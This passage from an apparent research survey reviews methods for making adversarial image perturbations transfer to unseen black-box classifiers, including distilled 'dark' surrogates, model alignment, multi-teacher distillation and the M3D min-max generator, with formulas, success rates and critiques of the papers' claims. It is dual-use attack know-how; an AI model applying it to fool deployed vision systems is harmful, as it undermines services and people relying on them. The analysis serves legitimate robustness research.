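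Soft labels might do this because they include similarities between classes that hard labels leave out. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a picture of a papillon also has features of other dog breeds with their own ImageNet classes. An attack that moves the picture towards another class probably depends on such shared features.

Training the surrogate to agree with a second network might also help, because each network relies partly on features peculiar to its own architecture and starting weights. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers in *Common Knowledge Learning for Generating Transferable Adversarial Examples* and found that attacks generally transferred less well between models whose predicted probabilities differed more. MI-FGSM attacks crafted on a ResNet-18 surrogate fooled an Inception-v3 62.81% of the time but a small vision transformer, ViT-S,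 only 37.17%. But models with similar predictions also tend to have similar architectures, so the comparison doesn't show that the predictions cause the difference in transfer.

### One teacher and mixed pictures

The dark surrogate of Yang and colleagues starts from random weights and learns only from a teacher's soft labels, with no hard-label term and a temperature of 1:

$$L=\mathrm{CE}\big(p^{\text{teacher}}(\tilde x),\,p^{S}(\tilde x)\big)$$

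Here x̃ is a mixed picture, usually made by CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another. CutMix normally sets the label by area, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% lorry gets those two probabilities. The dark surrogate instead learns the teacher's predicted probabilities for the mixed picture, including those for other classes.

Mixing the images matters because a teacher often gives nearly all the probability to one class on images it was trained on, so its soft labels are almost the same as hard labels. On CIFAR-10 with single-step FGSM, adversarial examples made on a ResNet-18 distilled with unmixed images fooled a DenseNet-121 74.1% of the time, compared with 73.0% for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 90.7% for one distilled with CutMix.

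On ImageNet, the victims were three ordinary Inception-type networks and six defended models. The attack combined momentum with several other techniques for improving transfer and used a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows success rates averaged over all nine victims.

| Surrogate | Ordinary training (%) | ResNet-18 teacher (%) | DenseNet-121 teacher (%) | MobileNetV2 teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
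| ResNet-18 | 60.4 | 78.3 | 71.9 | 81.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 60.0 | 90.2 | 79.6 | 87.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 50.9 | 72.2 | 59.6 | 60.8 |

Every teacher helped every surrogate. Training a dark surrogate takes about as long as ordinary training, provided that the attacker already has a teacher.

The most informative ablation kept the mixed images and changed only the labels. A ResNet-18 trained on CutMix images with the usual area-based labels averaged 52.0%, worse than ordinary training. Training on the same images with the teacher's labels gave 78.3%. In a separate test without mixing, success fell as Yang and colleagues gave the true label more weight in the loss.

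### Fine-tuning towards a witness

Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, start from a surrogate that is already trained. They fine-tune it to match the predictions of an independently trained model, which they call the witness. With n witnesses, the loss is the average divergence between the surrogate's predictions and theirs:

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{S}(x),\,p^{W_i}(x)\big)$$

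This "model alignment" concerns the models' outputs, unlike gradient alignment, which compares their gradients. Ma and colleagues fine-tune the surrogate for one epoch (one pass through the training pictures) because longer fine-tuning might overfit it to the witness. The convolutional networks had originally trained for 90 epochs and the transformers for 300. The researchers tried three learning rates for the fine-tuning.

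They attacked ImageNet models with 20 steps of PGD and a perturbation budget of 4/255. They tested only images that both the surrogate and the victim classified correctly and that a direct attack could make each model misclassify. The table shows success rates for a ResNet-50 surrogate.

| Witness | VGG-19 (%) | DenseNet-121 (%) | Inception-v3 (%) | ViT-B (%) | Swin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
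| None | 43.5 | 50.6 | 36.1 | 18.9 | 22.7 |
| Another ResNet-50 | 50.1 | 59.6 | 40.8 | 19.3 | 25.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 67.9 | 78.5 | 55.2 | 20.5 | 32.3 |
| ViT-B | 33.4 | 37.8 | 27.6 | 17.7 | 18.5 |

Using a ResNet-18 as the witness raised attack success against the convolutional victims by 19 to 28 percentage points, but hardly changed it against ViT-B. A stronger attack didn't close the gap between the two. With momentum, 40 steps and a budget of 8/255, adversarial examples from the aligned ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 95.9% of the time and ViT-B 33.1% of the time, up from 79.6% and 25.2%.

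Every witness the researchers tried, whether convolutional or transformer, improved the attacks from a ViT-B surrogate. With the much smaller ViT-T as witness, the attack success rate against ViT-S rose from 44.6% to 89.6%. Against DenseNet-121, it rose from 22.0% to 33.3% with ViT-T and to 38.6% with ResNet-50.

Ma and colleagues also tried matching the features just before the final layer, but the results depended heavily on the distance measure. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a ResNet-18 witness, one version of feature matching raised success against DenseNet-121 by 28.9 points, about as much as matching the outputs did, while another raised it by only 3.4.

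### Several teachers at once

With more than one teacher, the student can match them all at once or take them in turn. Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025), in *Teach Me to Trick*, tried both on CIFAR-10. Their teachers were a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161, the student was a ResNet-18 and the victim was a GoogLeNet. The loss for joint teaching by K teachers is

$$L=\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,p^{S}\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{T_i}\,\Vert\,p^{S}\big)$$

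where α is the weight on the true label and p^{T_i} is the prediction of teacher i. In the alternating version, only one teacher contributes at a time, and the teachers swap every four epochs. Training took at most 100 epochs on a single laptop graphics card. The attacks were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is more than a cap of 16 would allow.

| Model attacked | FGSM success (%) | PGD success, 10 steps (%) | PGD time for 10,000 pictures (seconds) |
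|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 teacher | 78 | 93 | 70 |
| DenseNet-161 teacher | 76 | 91 | 140 |
| Both teachers together | 77 | 96 | 201 |
| Student, alternating teachers | 86 | 95 | 33 |
| Student, joint teachers | 83 | 93 | 32 |

The students did better than their teachers with one step and about as well with ten. But Pradhan and colleagues did not include a ResNet-18 trained without teachers in the comparison, so the advantage could come from the smaller architecture rather than the distillation. They also chose the reported settings by their success against the victim, which an attacker without queries could not do.

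Raising the temperature from 1 to 5 reduced the alternating student's PGD success from 95% to 85%. The researchers suggest that very soft labels hide the class boundaries. They also conclude, contrary to Yang and colleagues, that including the true label helps, but their evidence is mixed. At temperature 1 and the higher learning rate, including the true label raised the alternating student's PGD success from 94% to 95%, but at the lower rate it reduced success from 90% to 88%.

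Yang, Guo and colleagues chose more varied teachers, namely a ResNet-50, an Inception-v3, a Swin transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention. Their loss also makes the student's input gradient match the teachers' gradients:

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\mathrm{KL}_i+\lambda\,\Big\lVert\nabla_x J_S(x)-\sum_{i=1}^{4}\tilde g_i\Big\rVert^2$$

KL_i is the divergence between the student's outputs and those of teacher i, and g̃_i is that teacher's gradient after an adjustment. When the gradients of two teachers point in conflicting directions, with a negative dot product, the method removes the conflicting part:

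$$g_i\leftarrow g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{g_j\cdot g_j}\,g_j$$

Otherwise, a student that moved closer to the sum of the gradients could move further from one of the teachers.

The student trained for up to 600 epochs on CIFAR-10. With MI-FGSM and a budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 student raised attack success against two victims that were not teachers, from 74.75% to 88.37% for DenseNet-121 and from 37.17% to 62.14% for ViT-S. A Swin student raised success against DenseNet-121 from 17.23% to 27.64%. The baselines were existing pretrained models, so part of these gains may come from a different training schedule.

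### Poor teachers and small students

The last row of the ResNet-50 table shows that a poorly chosen teacher can make attacks less successful. A ViT-B witness reduced success against all ten victims that Ma and colleagues tested, including ViT-B itself, and a Swin witness did the same. Learning to imitate a model's outputs is therefore not enough to make a surrogate better at fooling that kind of model.

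Ma and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks have more trouble learning a transformer's features than the reverse. They cite earlier work in which a ResNet needed more layers to match a transformer's internal features than a transformer needed to match a ResNet's. One epoch of training may also be too short. The ResNet-18 student of Yang, Guo and colleagues learned from a Swin transformer for much longer, alongside other teachers, and the success rate of its attacks against Swin rose from 45.99% to 82.02%.

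A mixture of teachers may protect against a poor choice of teacher. Yang, Guo and colleagues distilled each of three sets of four teachers into a ResNet-18. DenseNet-121 is the fairest victim for comparing the sets because it was in none of them. Although DenseNet-121 is convolutional, the mixed set worked best against it. Attacks succeeded 88.37% of the time with two convolutional and two non-convolutional teachers, compared with 81.87% with four convolutional teachers and 82.80% with four non-convolutional ones.

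Adding more teachers of the same kind does little. When Ma and colleagues increased the number of ResNet-18 witnesses from one to four, a ResNet-50 surrogate's success rose by less than one percentage point against DenseNet-121 and by about 2.6 points against Swin.

The relative sizes of teacher and student also matter. In model alignment, a large surrogate gained most from a small witness. A ResNet-50 surrogate gained 27.9 points against DenseNet-121 when fine-tuned towards a ResNet-18 witness, but only 4.4 with a ResNet-101 witness. A smaller ResNet-18 surrogate changed by less than two points against every victim when fine-tuned towards a ResNet-50, and lost up to 5.1 points when fine-tuned towards a ResNet-101.

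Ma and colleagues suggest that small models concentrate on features that other models share because they lack the capacity to learn features that people can't perceive. But small models may instead be less certain about their training images, which would make their soft labels more informative. These experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Size alone is a poor guide to choosing a teacher. Ma and colleagues found that DenseNet-121, with about 8 million parameters, was often the best witness, which they attribute to its small size. In the table of dark surrogates, it was the worst teacher for all three students, and the larger ResNet-18, with about 11 million parameters, did better.

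Small students can also gain when they train from scratch. The ResNet-18 taught by four networks improved greatly, and MobileNetV2, the smallest student in the dark surrogate experiments, gained 21 points from a ResNet-18 teacher. The failures of small surrogates in model alignment may therefore be specific to fine-tuning for one epoch with a single large witness.

### Smoother surrogates or better-aligned gradients?

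Ma and colleagues favour smoothness as the explanation. They plotted the loss around one picture for which the ordinary surrogate's attack failed to transfer and the aligned surrogate's attack succeeded. The ordinary surrogate's adversarial example lay on a sharp peak that was absent from the victim's loss, and the aligned surrogate's lay in a flatter region. They chose this picture because the two attacks had different outcomes, so their averages over 1,000 ImageNet pictures are better evidence. The table compares a ResNet-50 before and after alignment with a ResNet-18.

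| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length, clean pictures | 0.056 | 0.032 |
| Gradient length, PGD examples | 0.453 | 0.171 |
| Largest curvature, clean pictures | 4.16 | 1.25 |
| Largest curvature, PGD examples | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The curvature is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and measures how fast the gradient can change. Both measures fell in every case, but that alone does not make a better attack, because multiplying the loss by a constant between 0 and 1 would reduce both without changing the direction of any step.

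The ratio of curvature to gradient length is more relevant because it indicates how quickly the gradient can change direction. On clean images it fell from about 74 to 39, so the gradient at the starting point probably became a better approximation of the gradient nearby. On PGD examples it rose from about 0.22 to 0.29. These figures are rough because they are ratios of averages, but the benefit seems to come mainly near the start of an attack.

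The smoothness that soft labels generally produce can't be the whole explanation. Ordinary CutMix also uses soft labels, and Ma and colleagues cite work showing that such training smooths a model, but Yang and colleagues found that CutMix reduced transfer. The transformer witnesses also supplied soft labels and made transfer worse. Neither team reports how smooth these unsuccessful surrogates were, which would be a useful check. Wu (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks with Model Self-Enhancement*, pursues flatness more directly by combining self-distillation with training designed to flatten the loss.

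Better gradient alignment is the main rival explanation. After ResNet-50 was distilled from ResNet-18, the cosine similarity between their input gradients rose from 0.043 to 0.096. For ViT-B and ViT-T, it rose from 0.026 to 0.063. By the first-order formula, following the surrogate's gradient would achieve about 10% of the largest possible increase in ResNet-18's loss, up from 4%. Fidelity, the share of images on which the two ResNets agreed, rose only from 80.7% to 82.4%.

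However, Ma and colleagues measured these cosines between the surrogate and its witness, whereas an attacker needs the surrogate to align better with the victim. They also found that perturbations from aligned surrogates contained more low-frequency patterns, which earlier work associates with features that people can recognise and that models share. This is indirect evidence for the idea of shared features.

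Yang, Guo and colleagues tested gradient matching by removing it from their loss. The success rate of attacks from a ResNet-18 student fell from 87.66% to 86.90% on VGG-16, from 82.02% to 78.85% on Swin, and from 62.14% to 59.93% on ViT-S. These drops of 0.8 to 3.2 points are small compared with the 14 to 36 points that the whole method added. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't require explicit gradient matching, although matching the outputs on many images may also bring the gradients closer together.

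Training with a teacher changes both a surrogate's smoothness and its gradient alignment, so the evidence does not separate their effects on transfer. A better test would compare transfer from a surrogate trained with a teacher and an equally smooth one trained without. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical framework for why model alignment works.

### Comparison with attacking the teachers together

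A third possible explanation is that distillation combines several models into one, with an effect similar to attacking several models at once, for example by averaging their outputs. The dark surrogate's gains from a single teacher are evidence against this. In model alignment, however, the surrogate keeps some of its own training, so aligning it with even one witness model could blend two models.

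But a blend should presumably do about as well as the two models together, and the aligned surrogate did better. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues compared these surrogates:

| Surrogate | VGG-19 (%) | DenseNet-121 (%) | Inception-v3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.9 | 75.9 | 49.6 |
| ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 together | 75.9 | 85.4 | 60.1 |
| ResNet-50 aligned with ResNet-18 | 90.6 | 92.5 | 71.4 |
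| Two ResNet-50s and two ResNet-18s together | 93.0 | 98.3 | 78.6 |
| Two aligned ResNet-50s | 96.1 | 98.7 | 84.7 |

One aligned network beat the two-model ensemble while computing fewer gradients per step, but the four-model ensemble beat the single aligned network.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues also compares surrogates on four vision transformers that were in none of the surrogate sets. With MI-FGSM, an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate had an average success rate of 22.8%, compared with 45.4% for the dark surrogate, 54.4% for an ensemble of four convolutional networks and 59.2% for model alignment. This shows that a single distilled network can match a fairly strong ensemble on victims with a different architecture, although the methods were not compared using identical teachers.

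None of these studies compares the ensemble and the distilled surrogate at equal total computation. The results of Pradhan and colleagues come closest, if one counts only the attack. Their student took 33 seconds to attack 10,000 pictures with ten steps of PGD and succeeded 95% of the time. A single step on both teachers would take roughly 20 seconds, a tenth of the time for ten steps, and succeeded 77% of the time. An attacker with about half a minute would therefore probably do better with the student. Ten steps on both teachers took longer but succeeded slightly more often, at 96%.

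Once training is counted, model alignment saves computation only if the attacker uses it on more than 64,000 pictures. One epoch on ImageNet requires a training gradient for about 1.28 million pictures. A 20-step attack on a ResNet-50 needs 20 gradients per picture, so the epoch takes at least as much computation as attacking 64,000 pictures, and removing a ResNet-18 from the ensemble saves less per picture than that attack uses. For smaller jobs, the attacker could use the same computation for a larger ensemble or more steps. The stronger argument for model alignment is that it fooled more victims than the two original models did together, which may justify the extra computation.

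### Inverse knowledge distillation

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Inverse Knowledge Distillation*, borrow the loss from distillation but do not train any model. Their method leaves the surrogate's weights alone and changes what the attack maximises:

$$\max_{x'}\; J(x',y)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{S}(x)\,\Vert\,p^{S}(x')\big)$$

The added term rewards the attack for moving the surrogate's prediction away from the one it makes for the clean image. Wu and colleagues argue that this makes the attack's gradients more varied and keeps the attack from depending on one surrogate's decision boundary.

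They tested the method on ImageNet with ten steps and a budget of 16/255. Added to MI-FGSM, it raised average success against other models from 52.9% to 55.7% with a ResNet-50 surrogate, from 37.4% to 42.3% with a VGG-19, and from 52.8% to 53.9% with a ResNet-101. The largest average gain with any attack was 6.8 points, and in one combination success fell by 0.1 points. These gains are smaller than most gains from retraining or fine-tuning the surrogate, but the attacker needs no second model or training.

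The proposed explanation is doubtful, because the formula changes the ordinary attack very little. Write p for the surrogate's prediction for the clean picture, q for its prediction for the attacked picture, and y for the true label as a list with a single 1. The gradient of the new objective with respect to the surrogate's raw scores is

$$(q-y)+\gamma(q-p)=(1+\gamma)\left(q-\frac{y+\gamma p}{1+\gamma}\right)$$

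The factor 1 + γ has no effect in MI-FGSM, which rescales each gradient. The attack is therefore an ordinary one, except that it replaces the true label with a blend of that label and the surrogate's prediction on the clean input. Wu and colleagues set γ to 0.01, so if the surrogate gives the correct class a probability of 0.8, the blended label gives it 0.998. Such a small change should rarely alter the sign of a gradient entry, which makes gains of several points hard to explain.

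The choice of loss raises a similar problem. Wu and colleagues report average success rates of 65.2% with the KL divergence, 63.4% with cross-entropy and 63.2% with squared error, and conclude that KL works best. But the paper's own formulas show that the KL divergence and cross-entropy have the same gradient here, as they do in ordinary distillation, so they should produce the same adversarial examples. The 1.8-point difference between them must come from something else, such as randomness in the attacks or the way the code scales each loss. Some of the gains over the ordinary attacks could have similar causes.

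## A domain adaptation bound and the min-max training built on it

Distilling other models may make a surrogate more typical of image classifiers, but it doesn't limit how differently an unseen victim may behave. Domain adaptation theory addresses a similar problem by bounding a classifier's error on unlabeled data. Zhao and colleagues adapted this kind of bound to unseen victims and built their attack, M3D, on the result.

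### The bound for unlabelled data

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a spam filter that is trained on existing users' labelled email (the source) and must then work for a new user who has labelled none (the target). Without those labels, nobody can directly measure the filter's error on the new user's email.

Disagreement between two classifiers, however, can be measured without labels. Write e_P(h, h′) for the share of source items to which classifiers h and h′ give different labels, and e_Q(h, h′) for the same share on the target. With one classifier in the brackets, e_P(h) and e_Q(h) are the shares that h gets wrong. The hypothesis discrepancy between the two domains is the largest change in disagreement that any pair of classifiers shows:

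$$\mathrm{disc}(P,Q)=\sup_{h,h'\in H}\big|e_P(h,h')-e_Q(h,h')\big|$$

H is the class of classifiers under consideration, "hypothesis" is the theory's word for a classifier, and sup means the largest value. Ben-David and colleagues work with twice this quantity, which they call the HΔH-divergence. Their bound for two-label problems is

$$e_Q(h)\le e_P(h)+\mathrm{disc}(P,Q)+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h\in H}\big[e_P(h)+e_Q(h)\big]$$

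The proof uses the triangle inequality. If two labellings differ on an item, at least one of them must differ from any third labelling. Let h* be the classifier with the smallest combined error, λ. Then

$$\begin{aligned} e_Q(h)&\le e_Q(h^*)+e_Q(h,h^*)\\ &\le e_Q(h^*)+e_P(h,h^*)+\mathrm{disc}(P,Q)\\ &\le e_Q(h^*)+e_P(h^*)+e_P(h)+\mathrm{disc}(P,Q) \end{aligned}$$

The middle step bounds the disagreement between h and h* on the target by their disagreement on the source plus the discrepancy. If the spam filter gets 3% of the existing users' email wrong, the discrepancy is 0.10 and λ is 0.04, then the filter gets at most 17% of the new user's email wrong. The learner has to assume that λ is small, because measuring it would require target labels.

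Ben-David and colleagues chose this discrepancy over total variation, the distance that *TRS* uses in its guarantee of transfer. Total variation counts differences between the domains that no classifier in H could detect, and nobody can estimate it reliably from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. The hypothesis discrepancy can be estimated, but at a price that depends on how flexible the class is. With m unlabelled items from each domain, the bound grows by

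$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

where v is the VC dimension, a measure of flexibility, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. For v = 10, m = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, this adds 0.20. For a class with a VC dimension of a million and as many items as the ImageNet training set, it adds about 19, which is useless for an error rate that can't exceed 1.

### Training two classifiers to disagree

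The bound can still suggest how to train a network. Saito, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, split a network into a feature extractor and two classifiers that read the same features. Training repeats three steps:

1. Train all three parts to label the source images correctly.
2. Freeze the extractor. Train the two classifiers to disagree as much as possible on the target images while still labelling the source images correctly.
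3. Freeze the classifiers. Train the extractor to produce target features on which they agree.

Disagreement here means the absolute difference between the probabilities that the two classifiers give to a class, averaged over all the classes.

Two classifiers that are both accurate on the source must mostly agree there, so e_P(h, h′) is close to zero. The discrepancy is then roughly the largest disagreement on the target. Step 2 trains the classifiers to maximize this disagreement, and step 3 trains the extractor to reduce it. Results became much worse without the requirement that the classifiers stay accurate on the source.

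Saito and colleagues showed why step 2 is needed on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes. The target was the source rotated by 30 degrees. Two classifiers trained only on the source had almost the same boundary despite starting from different weights, so they would have agreed on most target points, including those they got wrong. When trained to disagree, they differed on a large part of the target. With step 3 added, they agreed again and labelled most of the target correctly.

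On VisDA, where the source is computer-rendered objects and the target is photographs, the method raised accuracy from 52.4% to 71.9%. The domain classifier of Ganin and colleagues reached 57.4%. Saito and colleagues argue that a domain classifier ignores the boundaries between classes, so it may leave target features close to those boundaries.

Agreement between the classifiers doesn't guarantee correct labels, since both may make the same mistake. The bound accounts for this case with λ, but λ is never measured during training.

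### From unseen labels to an unseen victim

M3D keeps the game between two classifiers and a third network but applies it to adversarial images:

| | Maximum classifier discrepancy | M3D |
|---|---|---|
| What is unknown | Labels of the target images | The victim |
| The two classifiers stay accurate on | Labelled source images | Clean images |
| They disagree on | Target images | Adversarial images |
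| The third network improves | Features | Adversarial images |

The theorem concerns targeted attacks. Let Q now be the distribution of adversarial images, t the class the attacker wants, S the surrogate and V the victim. Write e_Q(V, t) for the share of adversarial images to which the victim does not give class t, which is the attack's failure rate. The triangle inequality gives

$$e_Q(V,t)\le e_Q(S,t)+e_Q(S,V)$$

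In words, if the victim does not answer t, then either the surrogate does not answer t or the two models disagree. The attacker can measure the surrogate's term but not the disagreement with the victim. Zhao and colleagues therefore assume that both models belong to a class H of classifiers that do well on the task, and replace the unknown disagreement with the largest one between any two members:

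$$e_Q(V,t)\le e_Q(S,t)+\sup_{h,h'\in H}e_Q(h,h')$$

Suppose the attack fails on the surrogate for 2% of images, and no two models in the class disagree on more than 30% of them. The failure rate on any victim in the class is then at most 2% + 30% = 32%, so the attack succeeds at least 68% of the time. If the attacker somehow knew that this surrogate and this victim disagreed on only 5% of the images, the bound on the failure rate would fall to 7%.

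This result is simpler than the bound for domain adaptation. It involves only one distribution of images, and λ disappears because the attacker already knows the desired label. The two remaining terms are useful for designing an attack because neither involves the particular victim, so an attacker can try to reduce both without querying it.

Both terms are necessary. Accurate models mostly agree on unaltered photographs, so leaving the photographs unchanged would keep disagreement low, but the models would assign class t to almost none of them.

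The bound is looser than necessary because it uses the largest disagreement between any two members of H. The surrogate is already known, so the largest disagreement between it and any other member would be enough for the proof. By the triangle inequality, this is at least half the largest disagreement over all pairs and at most equal to it. In the example it could be as low as 0.15, which would reduce the limit on failure from 32% to 17%. *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) made the corresponding change to the older theory by fixing one classifier and searching only for the other, which also makes the largest value easier to find.

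The theorem has another term, which accounts for measuring both quantities on a finite sample of n images. Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary for Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, give it as

$$\Omega = 2R(H)+2R(H_{\mathrm{dis}})+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For δ = 0.05 and the 49,950 training images, the last part is only about 0.012. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels, and H_dis is the class of disagreements between pairs from H. If H can fit any labels on the sample, each of the first two parts equals 1 and the bound is uninformative. Large networks can often fit random labels, and requiring them to be accurate on clean images may not restrict them much on adversarial ones. Zhao and colleagues call Ω a minor term and leave it out of the training objective. This is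 reasonable for designing an attack, but a numerical guarantee would have to include Ω.

### The training loop

M3D trains a generator G, a network that takes a clean picture and returns an adversarial one, against two surrogates, S₁ and S₂. Both surrogates have the same architecture. The loop uses three losses:

$$L_{\mathrm{attack}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(t,S_1(G(x))\big)+\mathrm{CE}\big(t,S_2(G(x))\big)$$

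$$L_{\mathrm{dis}}=\big\lVert S_1(G(x))-S_2(G(x))\big\rVert_1$$

$$L_{\mathrm{clean}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(y,S_1(x)\big)+\mathrm{CE}\big(y,S_2(x)\big)$$

L_dis is the sum of the absolute differences between the surrogates' class probabilities. Each round goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean pictures and pass them through the generator. Smooth its output and clip every pixel value to within the perturbation budget.
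2. Freeze the surrogates and update the generator to reduce L_attack + L_dis. It learns to make both surrogates answer t and to give similar probabilities.
3. Freeze the generator and update the surrogates to reduce L_clean − L_dis. They learn to stay accurate on the clean pictures while disagreeing on the adversarial ones.

An attack on one fixed surrogate can stop as soon as the picture is just inside that surrogate's region for class t. In M3D, the surrogates then move their boundaries until at least one of them assigns t a lower probability. The generator therefore has to push later pictures further into the region that both surrogates assign to t, where a victim with a somewhat different boundary is more likely to classify them as t too.

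The surrogates must start from different weights. Two identical networks trained on the same pictures would have no disagreement to enlarge and would receive the same updates. Zhao and colleagues use a standard pretrained network as one surrogate and fine-tune a copy of it on ImageNet for a few more steps to make the other.

Cross-entropy does not obey the triangle inequality, so L_attack isn't the quantity in the theorem. This mismatch does little harm, because reducing the cross-entropy lowers an upper bound on a measure of attack error that does obey the inequality, the L1 distance. If a surrogate gives class t a probability of p, the L1 distance between its output and complete certainty in t is 2(1 − p), which never exceeds twice the cross-entropy, −2 ln p.

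A trained generator produces each adversarial example in one pass, without computing gradients. But each generator can target only one class, so an attacker would have to train 1,000 generators to cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Zhao and colleagues list this as the method's main limitation.

### Results on ImageNet

Zhao and colleagues tested M3D on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. For each target class, they attacked the images from all the other classes. The best earlier method was TTP, from *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021). TTP also trains a generator for each target class, but against one fixed network. The generator learns to produce adversarial images whose internal features in that network match those of real images from the target class. The TTP figures come from that paper, and M3D used the same generator architecture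 and data augmentation.

| Surrogate | Victim | TTP (targeted success, %) | M3D (targeted success, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | 45.87 | 81.91 |
| VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | 27.18 | 68.41 |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | 58.90 | 92.73 |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | 57.11 | 90.06 |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | 78.15 | 92.41 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | 80.56 | 93.85 |

For comparison, MI-FGSM succeeded only 0.36% of the time from VGG-19 to ResNet-152. M3D improved most on TTP where TTP was weakest. Averaged across four victims, the gain was 36.69 percentage points with VGG-19 as the surrogate and 13.98 points with ResNet-50. Against Google's commercial image-recognition service, M3D succeeded for 23% to 61% of images, depending on the target class, and TTP for 0% to 26%. M3D also had the highest average among generative attacks when Wang and colleagues re-tested it in 2026.

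These success rates show roughly how often the surrogate and victim disagreed. On the surrogate, VGG-19, TTP failed for 1.46% of images and M3D for 0.78%, so both had almost eliminated the surrogate's error. On the victim, ResNet-152, they failed for 72.82% and 31.59%. By the triangle inequality, the two models must have disagreed on 71% to 74% of TTP's images but only 31% to 32% of M3D's. Nearly all of M3D's improvement for this pair therefore came from lower disagreement, which M3D is designed to achieve.

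Two other results fit the idea that M3D moves images deeper into the target class. M3D and TTP caused victim models to misclassify images about equally often, but M3D more often made them choose the target class. Zhao and colleagues also showed classifiers the perturbations alone, rescaled to a visible range. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, VGG-19 assigned 45.62% of M3D's perturbations to the target class, compared with 25.02% of TTP's. The perturbations evidently contain patterns of the target class that different networks recognise.

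Adversarially trained victims were much harder to fool. Against two ResNet-50s trained to withstand changes of 0.5/255 and 1/255, M3D succeeded 7.82% and 0.85% of the time, and TTP succeeded 4.63% and 0.56% of the time. The defences worked even though the attacks were allowed changes 32 and 16 times as large as those used in training.

### What the bound can guarantee

The result for the more robust ResNet-50 shows how a single model can make the bound uninformative. The attack failed on 99.15% of images against that victim but on only 1.67% against the ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate, so the two models disagreed on at least 97% of the images. For any model class that contains both, the upper bound on the failure rate is at least 99.15%. The success rate it guarantees is therefore at most 0.85%, even against ordinary victims such as VGG-19, where M3D succeeded 92.41% of the time.

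Requiring higher accuracy would not easily exclude such models. The two robust networks come from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), which reports that they correctly label 73.73% and 72.05% of clean ImageNet images. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 75.80% and an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches 69.79%, so any threshold low enough to admit the ResNet-18 would also admit both robust networks.

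Defining H only by accuracy on the task causes a more basic problem. Suppose the adversarial images never occur among ordinary photographs. Then H can contain one classifier that labels every photograph correctly and outputs t on every adversarial image, and another that labels the photographs equally well but outputs something else on every adversarial image. The largest disagreement is therefore 1 whatever the generator does. A useful bound requires restricting H further, for example to networks that ordinary training produces.

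But the victim has to belong to the restricted class, and an attacker without queries can't check whether it does. Broadening the class covers more victims but raises the bound, which may then guarantee nothing. Zheng and colleagues avoid the worst case by averaging over a distribution of models.

Even for a suitable class, the disagreement between M3D's two surrogates gives only a lower estimate of the largest disagreement between any pair in the class. Suppose the surrogates disagree on 5% of the adversarial images when the true maximum is 30%. An attacker who used 5% in the earlier example would expect at most 7% failures, although the theorem allows 32%. M3D's surrogates are especially likely to underestimate the maximum because they share an architecture and come from one pretrained network, so their disagreement may not reflect how differently a vision transformer would behave. Yang,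 Kim and Wang (2021), in *Multiple Classifiers Based Adversarial Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, raise a similar concern about using only two classifiers and extend the method of Saito and colleagues to any number.

The maximum is also hard to find. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, point out that bounds based on the HΔH-divergence are usually vacuous in practice, and are often intractable because they require a search over all pairs of classifiers. They instead fix the classifier being evaluated and train a single critic to agree with it on the source and disagree with it on the target. Their bound holds if the discrepancy for the true labels is no larger than the discrepancy for the critic.

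In their experiments, the tighter version of the bound held in 98.89% of cases with ordinary features, but in only 75.00% with features from domain-adversarial methods such as that of Ganin and colleagues, which indirectly keep the discrepancy small. This suggests that the bound is less reliable when training suppresses the disagreement it relies on. M3D's generator similarly learns to reduce the disagreement between its two surrogates, so low disagreement between them is weak evidence that other models agree. Measuring disagreement among networks that took no part in the training would be a better check.

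The choice of loss can cause a further underestimate. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that two existing losses for training critics can miss the true maximum when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data and flexible models. (The title's "surrogates" are substitute losses, not models.) They warn that an underestimate makes an error bound look tighter than it is and may make it false. Their own loss is −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability the critic gives to the label it should avoid. On data chosen adversarially to break the bound, with half of the data attacked, this loss found the largest disagreement of the three in every case.

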